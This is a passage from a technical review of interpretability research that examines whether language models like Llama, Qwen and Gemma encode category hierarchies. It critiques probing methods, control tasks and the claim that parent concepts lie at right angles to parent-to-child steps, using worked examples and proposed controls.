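The edits are better evidence that the model uses what LHE finds. For the prompt "Paris is part of", the edit subtracts the direction for France from the hidden state of "Paris" and adds the direction for Germany. It succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France. One edit made Llama 3.1 8B place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan. Another failed to change the model's answer for LeBron James from basketball player to tennis player.

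Success depended heavily on the prompt. Edits to Qwen3 14B worked for only 12% of organisms and 28% of people with the multiple-choice prompt, but for 47% and 78% with a simpler prompt that lists examples in the form "X is a Y". Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear, but whether they are linear should not depend this much on the wording of the question.

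These edits replace one parent with another at a single level. They show that the directions for India and Japan affect the answer, which would also be true if the model stored countries as a flat list. To test for a tree, researchers could change Silvassa's country from India to Japan and then ask for its region. If the model derives the region from the country, the answer should change from Southern Asia to Eastern Asia.

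### Separate levels and a possible tree

The accuracy scores don't test for a tree either, because LHE classifies each level separately and its answers don't have to lie on one path. For example, it correctly classified the dolphin as a cetacean but then as a fish, and it placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. A score that averages the levels gives partial credit for both. The share of names for which every level is right would better measure whether the categories fit together.

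Plots of the parent directions for Llama 3.1 8B look more like a tree. Directions for places in Africa lie near one another, as do those for Asia, which suggests that the model groups countries by continent as well as cities by country. Within a continent, directions from different levels lie apart, but this is weak evidence because Sakata and colleagues used different matrices to compute the levels, and that alone could have caused the separation.

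They also tested whether a matrix computed from one domain works in another. Accuracy often stayed fairly high, but edits worked much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. They conclude that the directions a model uses are specific to a domain. Fu and colleagues similarly needed separate matrices for animals and occupations. If a matrix computed from athletes and scientists can identify the parents of organisms, the parent's hidden state may already resemble its children's before W is applied. Running the classification without W would show how much of the accuracy comes from this resemblance.

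Sakata and colleagues nevertheless report that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain. They compared the domains using persistent homology, which records how points join into clusters and loops as the distance allowed between neighbours increases. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, against 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline without hierarchical labels, such as nouns from film reviews. However, the hierarchical vectors had passed through the matrices and been scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, whereas the nouns' hidden states came straight from the model. This difference in processing could by itself make the hierarchical domains resemble one another. To rule that out, we would need to put the nouns through the same steps.

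### Fitting WordNet's distances

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted a single map to a whole taxonomy. They used the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. The probe is a matrix B, chosen so that for words i and j with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ,

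‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖² ≈ d(i,j)

where d(i,j) is the number of WordNet links between the words.

The distance is squared because squared distances in flat space can match the distances in a tree exactly. In an exact fit, each link in the organism taxonomy has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and a category's vector is the sum of the vectors for the links between it and organism. Bird and fish share the link to animal and differ in two links, so the squared distance between them is 2. Bird and flower differ in four links, so theirs is 4. This fit needs one dimension per link. The probe that Orhan and colleagues evaluated has 200 dimensions, so it could only approximate a taxonomy of 35,352 nouns.

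To build that taxonomy, they matched each WordNet sense with the word most specific to it and removed 9,593 narrow senses of ambiguous words. They held out about 20% of the members of every category and measured the rank correlation between the probe's distances and WordNet's on these words. The best layer of Llama 2 13B reached 0.41, and the best layer of Pythia 1.4B, a smaller language model, reached 0.29. Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns from recorded speech, reached 0.10. The same kind of probe recovered grammatical trees much better, with correlations of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.76 respectively.

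Rank correlation can also be high when a probe recovers only flat groups. In a taxonomy with eight leaves, where every category splits in two for three levels, any two leaves are 2, 4 or 6 links apart. A probe that puts siblings close together and every other pair equally far apart captures none of the higher levels, but its rank correlation with the true distances is 0.68. A probe that separates only the two main branches, with all leaves in a branch equally close, scores 0.97. A correlation of 0.41 over WordNet therefore doesn't require more than one level of grouping.

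Part of the score may also come from the form of the words. Orhan and colleagues point out that "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and share a sound. They ran the probe on speech models trained on music, environmental sounds or French, and these scored in the same range as the models trained on English speech. Most of the speech models' correlation with WordNet therefore seems to come from acoustics, although training on English did help with individual categories. The English model identified the members of 167 of the 187 largest categories better than a model trained on environmental sounds did.

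"Dog" and "hunting dog" share a written word too, so text models need a similar control, but the study's random-network baseline is a speech model. Pythia's score rose during training and with model size, which shared spelling alone would not explain, and all the text models' best layers were in the middle of the network rather than at the input. So training contributes something to the match with WordNet, but this could be clusters of related nouns, perhaps learned from word co-occurrence, that are not arranged in a tree.

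### Clusters that the probe rearranges

Orhan and colleagues plotted Llama 2's hidden states for the nouns before and after applying the probe. The nouns first formed many small clusters with no clear organisation, but after the probe was applied, these clusters lay in larger groups that resembled WordNet's. They concluded that the WordNet tree exists only in a subspace of the model's activations, which the probe finds. But the probe could also have created the larger groups.

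Suppose a model has four tight clusters of words, for flowers, trees, birds and fish, with centres at right angles and equally far apart, and no levels above the clusters. A linear map can send these four centres to any four points, so researchers can fit one that brings birds near fish and flowers near trees. The word "trout", which was not used to fit the map, lies in the fish cluster and moves with it. The map therefore gives the right distances for unseen words, although the model never placed fish nearer to birds than to flowers. Researchers could just as easily fit a map to a taxonomy that pairs fish with flowers, and it would pass the same test.

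Hidden states in Llama 2 13B have 5,120 dimensions, so B contains more than a million adjustable numbers, easily enough to rearrange clusters. Holding out 20% of each category doesn't prevent this, because B can be fitted to place each category using the other 80%.

Orhan and colleagues acknowledge that exact distances may be too strict a target, since a model has little reason to place "dog" as precisely relative to "river" as to "cat". They fitted a second probe that only had to put each noun closer to its direct WordNet neighbours than to other nouns. It ranked neighbours better than the first probe and gave similar trends across layers and training. But they fitted it to WordNet's links, so, like the first probe, it could rearrange clusters.

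In Llama 2 13B, the subspaces selected by the probes for WordNet and for grammar had overlap scores between 0.038 and 0.042, on a scale where 0 means the subspaces are at right angles and 1 means they coincide. Two random 200-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space would score 200/5,120 on average, or about 0.039. The two probes therefore overlap about as much as chance predicts, so the low scores aren't evidence that the model represents meaning and grammar separately.

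The order of learning gives some independent evidence about levels in the hierarchy. Orhan and colleagues found that a category's size did not predict when it emerged. For example, primates, rodents and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs separated from felines. This conflicts with earlier theoretical work on simple networks, which implied a top-down order in which broad categories separate before narrow ones.

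### Controls for probes

Researchers often use a control task to check how much of a result comes from the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. In a part-of-speech task, "walk" might always be labelled a preposition. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer a linear map.

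But a control task that gives each word a random label is of little use when the test words are new. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best strategy on such a task is to memorise the words in the training data and guess the most frequent label for any others. A probe tested only on new words would therefore do badly on the control, however much it could memorise. Orhan and colleagues test on held-out nouns, so almost any success on the real taxonomy would look selective.

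The control can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on real labels. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but another test in the study supported the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing that helps with random labels.

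High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes a taxonomy. Giving each word a random label breaks up the clusters as well as any levels above them, so a model with only flat clusters would also have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far, in the case of taxonomies, when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

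A control for levels should keep the clusters intact. Researchers could keep sparrows and robins together as birds but move the whole bird category to a random place in the tree, perhaps beside hammers, do the same with other categories, and then refit the probe. If the probe recovers the scrambled tree as well as the real one, the levels above the clusters come from the fit. If it recovers the real tree better, the model's own arrangement must favour that tree. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks in a similar way for a different problem. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will work when transplanted, but a state's position in the reasoning already partly predicts whether it will work. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real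 labels among states at the same position.

LHE is less likely to impose a tree, because it computes W from eight examples and takes each parent's direction from the model's state for the parent's name. It shows that a city's hidden state contains information about its country and continent, but it doesn't fit the distances between countries or continents. Orhan and colleagues do fit such distances, but they test the probe on categories used to fit it. A stronger test would combine their probe with Sakata and colleagues' split, fitting B to several branches of WordNet and measuring distances in a held-out branch. The probe couldn't have learned which clusters in that branch belong together.

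## The claim that language models encode category hierarchies as right angles

A probe fitted to WordNet's distances can produce a tree that isn't present in the embeddings themselves. Park and colleagues derived a geometric prediction instead of fitting a tree. They started from a requirement on how a language model's output should change when a researcher alters one concept, and deduced that the vector for a general concept is at right angles to the step from it to a more specific one. They then looked for these right angles in Gemma 2B and LLaMA-3 8B. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for a talk in 2025; fewer than 2% of submissions were accepted for talks.

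### Choosing an inner product

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x). Each token y has an unembedding vector γ(y), and the softmax function converts the dot products between the two into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

The sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The formula uses only inner products between context vectors and token vectors, so it doesn't fix the angles between token vectors. Suppose γ(dog) is (1, 1) and γ(cat) is (1, −1), which are at right angles. If we double the first coordinate of every token vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, the probabilities stay the same, but the cosine between dog and cat rises from 0 to 0.6. More generally, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we can move the origin of the token vectors and apply any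 invertible matrix to them without affecting the output, as long as we make the matching change to the context vectors.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that any claim about representations has to specify which changes of description leave the representation the same. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but a stretch along one axis can change them. A right angle between concepts is therefore well defined only after a researcher chooses an inner product, the rule for computing dot products and hence angles.

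Park and colleagues use the "causal inner product", which Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) introduced in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. For example, a word can be male or female whether it is English or French. The causal inner product makes the directions for such concepts perpendicular. It also gives a concept the same direction for tokens and contexts, so the step from the token "king" to the token "queen" matches the step from the context "He is the" to the context "She is the".

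To estimate this inner product, the researchers whiten the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

The mean and covariance used for whitening are computed over the whole vocabulary, with each token counted once. The whitened vectors have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and their ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that gradient descent, the usual training method, can place independent concepts nearly at right angles under the ordinary dot product, even though the training objective doesn't single out that dot product. This is a reason to take the unwhitened vectors seriously too. But when Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the cosines between parents and parent-to-child steps were not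 close to 0, so this effect was not enough to produce right angles for category hierarchies.

### Steering towards a concept

In this framework, a concept is a set of tokens. Animal is the set of tokens that name animals, and mammal lies below it because every mammal token is also an animal token. To steer the model towards animal, a researcher adds a vector v(animal) to the context vector. This must make animal tokens more likely relative to other tokens, without changing the odds within any concept that lies inside animal or can vary independently of it. For example, steering towards animal may raise the odds of "dog" against "car", but it must not change the odds of mammal against bird.

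From here on, let the context vector be in the coordinates that match g. Adding v(animal) to it changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by

v(animal) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

If both tokens are animals, this must be 0, so "dog" and "sparrow" have the same dot product with v(animal), which we will call a token's score. By the same argument, "car" and "flower" have equal scores, since neither is an animal. The score therefore takes only two values, a higher one for animals and a lower one for everything else. This is the core of the paper's Theorem 4, which also shows that a suitable choice of origin makes the lower value 0.

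The theorem gives each concept vector a length. All animal tokens lie equally far along the direction of v(animal), and the researchers make the vector exactly that long:

v(animal) · g(y) = ‖v(animal)‖² if y is an animal, and 0 if it isn't

Without a definite length, v(mammal) − v(animal) would not be a definite vector, because we could stretch either term at will.

### Four right angles

Theorem 8 derives four right angles from these vectors.

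| Part | First vector | Vector at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | v(animal) | v(mammal) − v(animal) |
| (b) | v(animal) | v(bird) − v(mammal) |
| (c) | v(animal) − v(plant) | v(bird) − v(mammal) |
| (d) | v(mammal) − v(animal) | v(dog) − v(mammal) |

The proof of part (a) starts with the scores on v(mammal) − v(animal). All mammals have one score, all other animals have another, and everything else has 0. Steering along this vector therefore shifts the odds between mammals and other animals. Steering towards animal must not change those odds, because both groups are animals. Under the causal inner product, v(animal) is therefore at right angles to v(mammal) − v(animal).

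The inner product matters in the last step. The steering requirement relates v(animal) only to token vectors, while part (a) relates it to another steering vector. Yao and colleagues prove that, without an inner product, no method of converting one kind of vector into the other remains valid under every change of coordinates.

Subtracting part (a) for mammal from part (a) for bird gives (b). Birds and mammals are both non-plants, so v(plant) is also at right angles to v(bird) − v(mammal), and subtracting this result from (b) gives (c). Applying Pythagoras' theorem to the three pairs among animal, mammal and dog gives (d).

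Park and colleagues also describe categories with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}. They represent each category by the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors for its members. This is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four, both examples of a simplex. By part (b), the triangle for {mammal, bird, fish} is perpendicular to v(animal), so a taxonomy becomes a series of simplices, each perpendicular to the ones above it.

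The researchers prove that the vectors for a category's members form a simplex if the model can give the members any probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along that line could not raise the probability of fish without changing the odds of mammal against bird. But a simplex is weak evidence of a natural category, because any three vectors that aren't on a line form a triangle, and the definition applies equally to {dog, sandwich, running}. The paper's plots of Gemma's tokens are more informative, since animal words gather around the corner for their own class. However, the researchers used the same words to compute the corners. They had ChatGPT-4 generate the word lists and checked them by hand, because WordNet divides animals into groups such as "chordate" and "invertebrate" rather than the more familiar classes.

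### What exact vectors would imply

Theorem 8 applies only if all the vectors in it exist, with exactly the same score for every member and exactly 0 for every other token. Park and colleagues say training is unlikely to produce such vectors. They expect scores to spread a little around these two values, and the theorem doesn't bound how far the angles would then depart from 90 degrees.

The exact version of the claim requires tokens in small categories to have unusually long vectors. Whitening gives the scores along any unit vector a variance of 1. If 50 of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens belong to a category and all the others score the same, the 50 must score about √(256,000/50), or 72, along the category's direction. A token's score can't exceed the length of its vector, and the typical length of a whitened vector in 2,048 dimensions is √2,048, or about 45.

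Whitening also lets us calculate the angles between exact vectors directly. After whitening, the covariance over the vocabulary between tokens' scores on two vectors u and v is u · v, so the cosine between two concept vectors is the correlation between the tokens' scores on them.

Suppose a fraction p of the vocabulary are animals and a smaller fraction q are mammals, both small. For an exact score to have the variance that whitening imposes, v(animal) must have a squared length of about 1/p, and v(mammal) one of about 1/q. The correlation between being an animal and being a mammal is about √(q/p). Multiplying this by the two lengths gives

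v(animal) · v(mammal) ≈ √(q/p) × 1/√(pq) = 1/p ≈ ‖v(animal)‖²

which is part (a). With 500 animal tokens and 100 mammal tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, the cosine between v(animal) and v(mammal) − v(animal) would be within 0.001 of 0.

The calculation uses only the sizes of the sets and the fact that one contains the other, not the meanings of the words. If exact vectors exist for two nested sets of tokens, whitening produces the right angle. The empirical questions are whether these vectors exist, even approximately, and whether related categories that share no words have similar vectors.

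### Scores of held-out words

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet's synsets, which are sets of words that share a meaning. They gave each synset its own words and those of all the synsets below it, and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which were 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. They merged a synset with its child when it had only one, and used only one parent when a synset had several.

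To estimate a concept's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for a direction along which the category's words lie far from the rest of the vocabulary but close to one another. If m is the average of the category's whitened vectors and C is their covariance, the direction is

u = C⁻¹m, rescaled to length 1

and the concept vector is (u · m)u. Fifty words can't determine a covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions, so the researchers used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance with that of a cloud equally wide in all directions. They also tried using the average m as the concept vector, but the words' scores then varied more.

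For each synset, the researchers estimated the concept vector from 70% of the words and scored the other 30%, dividing each score by the vector's squared length. An exact vector would give 1 for members and 0 for other words. The training words average exactly 1 by construction, so the test relies on the held-out words. For most noun synsets in Gemma, the held-out words averaged near 1 and random words averaged near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the average for held-out words also fell to about 0.

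The shuffled result rules out the possibility that LDA in so many dimensions gives held-out words a high score whatever their vectors are. Words in the same WordNet category do have something in common in Gemma's unembeddings. But the test is easier than it looks, partly because the word lists include several forms of each word, so a random split can put "dog" in the training set and "dogs" in the test set. Shuffling breaks the link between the two forms along with every other link, so it can't show how much of the result comes from such pairs. A split that kept all forms of a word in the same set could show this.

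The comparison with random words is also an easy test to pass. Theorem 4 requires mammals, as well as cars, to score 0 on v(bird). A vector that picked out animals in general, or perhaps even concrete nouns, might give birds a high score and random words a low one. Comparing birds with words from sibling categories, such as mammals, would test whether the vector is specific to birds.

Finally, separate vectors for 593 synsets, however accurate, don't amount to a hierarchy, since flat groups would have them too.

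### The steering table

The researchers tested steering on three pairs of parent categories. For plant and animal, they scaled v(animal) − v(plant) to length 1 and added it to the context vectors. They recorded the change in log-odds for every pair of one plant token and one animal token, and for pairs from two child categories, mammal and reptile. The table gives means and standard deviations over the pairs.

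| Steering direction | Change for the parent pair | Child pair | Change for the child pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

An increase of 5.13 in the log-odds multiplies the odds of an animal token against a plant token by about 170. The odds of a reptile token against a mammal token hardly change on average, as the theory predicts.

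The steering experiment repeats the geometric test instead of independently testing the model's behaviour. Adding the steering vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by its dot product with the difference between their vectors, whatever the context, so a researcher could fill in the whole table without giving the model any text. The average difference between reptile and mammal tokens is also close to v(reptile) − v(mammal), so a mean near 0 for the child pair nearly restates part (c). An independent test would have to change an earlier layer and run the remaining layers on the result.

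Exact vectors would leave the odds unchanged for every mammal and reptile, so the entry would be 0 ± 0. The measured standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds for a typical pair change by a factor of about three. In a whitened vocabulary, the scores of two random tokens along any direction of length 1 differ by 0 ± 1.41. The child rows are therefore about what we would expect from a steering direction unrelated to the child categories. This is consistent with the theory, but many other directions would pass the same test.

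The large changes for the parent pairs also need a baseline, because for this table the researchers estimated the vectors from all of a category's words, including the ones whose odds they then measured. If we take two sets of 50 random whitened vectors and steer along the difference between their averages, the log-odds between members of the two sets change by about √(2 × 2,048/50), or 9. With 200 vectors in each set, the change is about 4.5. The held-out scores suggest that a real effect would remain for unseen words, but the table doesn't show how large it would be.

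### Cosines across WordNet

To test part (a) on the whole noun hierarchy, Park and colleagues plotted the cosine between each parent's vector and the step from parent to child. The cosines were close to 0. They reported similar results for part (d), for verbs and for LLaMA-3 8B.

Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the researchers ran a baseline that replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines moved far from 0, which they took as a sign that the right angles are not just a product of high dimension. But the random concept's vector appears twice in the calculation, once by itself and once subtracted from the child's vector. For two unrelated vectors r and c of equal length, the cosine between r and c − r is −0.71, so the baseline would have moved far from 0 even if all the concept vectors were random. The comparison does show that a child's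 vector contains a component along its true parent's vector, but shared word lists could produce that component.

Shuffling the unembeddings tests for this overlap effect, in which parent and child vectors resemble each other only because researchers estimated both from some of the same words. When the researchers used all the words, the cosines were close to 0 even after shuffling. They explain in their appendix that averaging nearly orthogonal vectors puts a parent at right angles to the step whatever the words mean, as in the earlier example with bird and fish. If the parent has N words and each word's vector has squared length d, v(parent) · v(child) and ‖v(parent)‖² both equal d/N.

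Park and colleagues therefore estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosines for the real embeddings stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled embeddings moved to about −0.2. They call −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions and conclude that the right angles reflect semantic structure.

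With shuffled vectors, the dot product between parent and child is still d/N on average after the split. But the parent is now an average of fewer words, so it is noisier and its squared length rises to d/(0.7N). The dot product between parent and step is therefore negative. Again using averages, the cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.14 if it has a fifth, so the overlap effect gives a cosine of about −0.2 under this split.

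The real embeddings avoid this because the words in a category share a direction. Averaging 70% of them gives nearly the same vector as averaging all of them, so the parent's length barely changes. The split therefore confirms the earlier evidence from the held-out scores that words in the same category resemble one another. It doesn't test for levels, because four tight, equally large clusters of flowers, trees, birds and fish, all at right angles to one another, would pass it even under a nonsense taxonomy. A related objection in the LessWrong posts on this geometry is that random vectors and invented categories can produce the same right angles.

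Similarity between siblings is better evidence for levels, because siblings such as mammal and bird share few or no words. Park and colleagues compared a heatmap of the cosines between the vectors for all the noun concepts with a heatmap of the concepts' distances in WordNet. Concepts close together in WordNet, including siblings, tended to have similar vectors. In the shuffled version, the vectors for parents and children were still similar because of their shared words, but those for siblings were nearly at right angles.

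The researchers say their theory predicts this similarity because v(mammal) and v(bird) both contain v(animal). But the steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird can point away from each other, which cancels the similarity that v(animal) contributes. In the example of four clusters, the vectors for bird and fish both contain the vector for animal and are still at right angles. In a whitened vocabulary, exact vectors for bird and mammal would always be nearly at right angles, because being a bird and being a mammal are almost uncorrelated when both are rare. The similarity in the heatmap must therefore come from inexact scores. Mammal words probably score above 0 on v(bird), which would violate Theorem 4 but is likely in a model with a real animal group.

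So the strongest sign of a hierarchy in these experiments is a departure from the idealised geometry. This fits Nava and Wyart's view that the hierarchy comes from word co-occurrence and need not involve exact right angles. The strength of the effect is still unclear, because Park and colleagues show a heatmap but give no overall figure for how well the cosines between concepts that share no words follow WordNet's distances.

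## Right angles in random vectors and invented categories

The first version of Park and colleagues' paper won first prize at a 2024 interpretability workshop, but it had few baselines. An objection soon appeared on the forum LessWrong, in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong, Neeraj Kayal and Nandi Schoots developed it in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which they presented at ICLR 2025. They argue that the right angles are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces" and so are not evidence of what a language model has learned.

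### Emotions, nonsense and an untrained matrix

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code, with its original settings, on material that should not have produced the same geometry. They had ChatGPT sort emotion words into joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They also made five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, including one that begins with banjo, skyscraper, avocado, sphinx and teacup. Finally, they kept the animal words but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. All three experiments gave plots much like the originals.

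The random matrix is the most informative of these because it contains nothing a model could have learned. Park and colleagues later got the same result when they shuffled Gemma's vectors among the tokens and used every word in each category. A commenter on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* had suspected that a shuffled control would fail in this way. The two groups therefore agree on the experimental result but disagree about whether any evidence of hierarchy remains after accounting for it.

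Polytopes, the convex shapes that Park and colleagues use for categories such as {mammal, bird, fish}, are even easier to obtain. Golechha and colleagues point out that if a category has fewer members than the space has dimensions, a new random vector has no chance of falling inside its polytope, because the polytope is flat in at least one direction. With more members than dimensions, a random vector could in principle fall inside, but in 2,048 dimensions this becomes likely only when the number of members has more than 300 digits. We should therefore expect any list of concepts to produce distinct corners.

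Park, the paper's first author, replied that its contribution was to give concept vectors a definite length, from which the polytopes follow. The theory also makes a more demanding prediction, that the tokens of each category gather at its corner. Random vectors appear to satisfy this too if the researcher plots the same tokens that determined the corners.

### Six tokens and two invented kinds

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* explains the right angles with a vocabulary of six tokens, the letters *a* to *f*, in six dimensions. With at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can put all the token vectors at right angles. Let each vector have length 1. The post calls *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and *d*, *e* and *f* "rubes", and makes *a* the only member of a subcategory called "lant".

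Let the vector for blegg be the mean of its members:

v(blegg) = (a + b + c) / 3

Its dot product with a is 1/3, because a appears in the mean with weight 1/3 and is at right angles to the other tokens. Its dot product with itself is 3 × (1/3)², which is also 1/3. Therefore

v(blegg) · (a − v(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

and the right angle between the parent and the step to the child is exact.

The post's version uses the sum a + b + c, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. This mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the summed vector is too long to meet Park and colleagues' definition of a concept vector.

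The right angle is exact for every nesting that anyone could invent, whichever letters are bleggs, and it still holds with a third level.

The example also leaves out the subtraction of the vocabulary mean in Park and colleagues' whitening formula. Including it would make the six token vectors sum to zero and change the cosine between any two from 0 to −0.2. The parent would still be exactly at right angles to the step, because all pairs would still have the same cosine.

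### The diagonals of a rhombus

The tokens don't have to be at right angles at all. Suppose the vector for animal is the average of the vectors for bird and fish. Then

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = (‖v(bird)‖² − ‖v(fish)‖²) / 4

The right angle is exact whenever the vectors for bird and fish are equally long, whatever the angle between them. This follows from the rule that the diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular, which holds in 2,048 dimensions as well as in two. The result is the same if we average bird with hammer instead of fish.

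A weaker version holds for parents with more children. If the parent is the mean of its tokens and each token belongs to exactly one child, the parent's dot products with the steps to its children average 0 when weighted by each child's number of tokens. One step can therefore have a positive dot product with the parent only if another has a negative one. This is true for any vectors and any inner product.

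Park and colleagues' experiments don't meet these conditions exactly, because they use LDA instead of the mean and leave out synsets with fewer than 50 words. But the researchers describe LDA and mean vectors as similar, and their own explanation of the right angles in shuffled data uses the mean. An average cosine near 0 across WordNet should therefore not be very surprising. How much the cosine varies between parent-child pairs would be more informative.

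### High dimension and whitening

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles. Golechha and colleagues argue that most pairs will be close to perpendicular. The typical size of the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is 1/√n, or 0.022 for Gemma, because the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of n products, each with variance 1/n². The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space also grows exponentially with its dimension, so a large vocabulary fits easily.

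This argument also requires the child's tokens to be on the parent's list. Nearly perpendicular vectors alone don't put a parent at right angles to the *step* from parent to child, since two unrelated concept vectors of equal length give a cosine of −0.71. If token vectors are random draws from a normal distribution and both concept vectors are means, the overlap makes the parent and the step statistically independent. Their cosine is then like that of any two random directions, 0 give or take 0.022, however many words each category has. The post's estimate that the errors are of order 1/√n is right, but it depends on shared words as well as high dimension.

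*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* suggests that a cosine would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√n to be convincing. This seems to be the wrong test, because the invented bleggs give a cosine of exactly 0. An unusually accurate right angle therefore wouldn't be a sign of meaning either.

The post is also a little too quick to blame whitening, which makes token vectors as perpendicular as possible on average but leaves plenty of room for tight groups of related words. If all the whitened vectors are equally long, the squared cosines between one token and the rest of Gemma's vocabulary add up to about 256,000/2,048 − 1, or 124. This gives the lowest average squared cosine possible for that many vectors in 2,048 dimensions. If the total is spread evenly over the vocabulary, the typical cosine is 0.022, the same as for random vectors. But the total can also be concentrated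 in a small group of tokens. The vocabulary would still be perfectly white if it consisted of about 2,000 bundles of 125 identical vectors, with each bundle nearly perpendicular to the others.

### A wrong parent as the control

Park and colleagues used random parents as a control to argue that high dimension doesn't explain their right angles. Nava and Wyart use the same control. Park repeated the argument in his reply to the critics, and he is correct that high dimension is not enough to explain them, but the six tokens show what the control detects instead.

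The post doesn't try a wrong parent, but we can calculate the result with a as the child and the mean of d, e and f as the parent. The dot product of this parent with a is 0, and its squared length is 1/3. The step from parent to child has length √(1 + 1/3), or 1.15, and the parent has length 0.58, so the cosine between them is −(1/3)/(0.58 × 1.15) = −0.5. A researcher who saw 0 for the true parent and −0.5 for a random one might conclude that the space encodes the blegg hierarchy, even though we made it up.

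Varying the parent's list shows which property matters.

| Tokens averaged to make the parent | Are they all of a's kind? | Is a on the list? | Cosine between parent and step to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | yes | yes | 0 |
| a, d, e | no | yes | 0 |
| d, e, f | no | no | −0.50 |
| b, c | yes | no | −0.58 |
| d, e | no | no | −0.58 |

The cosine is 0 when a is on the parent's list and negative when it isn't. Whether the other tokens are bleggs makes no difference, so when a is off the list, the other bleggs give the same negative cosine as two rubes.

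More generally, if a child has M perpendicular tokens of equal length and an unrelated parent has N, the cosine is −√(M/(M + N)). This is −0.71 when the categories are the same size, −0.30 when the parent is ten times as large as the child, and −0.89 when the parent is a quarter as large. Most synsets are small, so random concepts will often be small too, and this alone pushes the control further from 0. A fairer control would at least match the random parent's size to the true parent's, but it still wouldn't distinguish a learned hierarchy from a shared word list.

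### Samples that still overlap

Park replied that estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words disrupts set inclusion. The parent's sample no longer contains every word in the child's, but most of the overlap remains.

Suppose a parent category has 100 words, 50 of which belong to the child. The parent's sample has 70 words and the child's has 35. Each of those 35 words has a 70% chance of also being in the parent's sample, so the samples share about 25 words. The table gives the expected cosines for shuffled vectors, where different words' vectors are unrelated, if each concept vector is the mean of its sample. The last row uses samples of the same sizes that share no words.

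| Share of the child's sample that is also in the parent's | Child half the parent's size | Child a fifth of the parent's size |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| 0% | −0.58 | −0.41 |

The shuffled vectors give a value of about −0.2, which is close to the value in the middle row and well short of the one in the last row. The real vectors stay near 0 because words within a category resemble one another, and that resemblance doesn't show that the categories are nested.

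Two further comparisons could show this. One would estimate the parent vector only from words outside the child category. For example, a researcher could estimate animal from birds, fish and reptiles, estimate mammal from mammals, and test whether mammal is closer to this animal vector than to a plant vector built from the same number of words. If the model has only flat, perpendicular groups, both cosines will be about 0. If it has a general animal component, mammal's cosine with animal will be higher than its cosine with plant.

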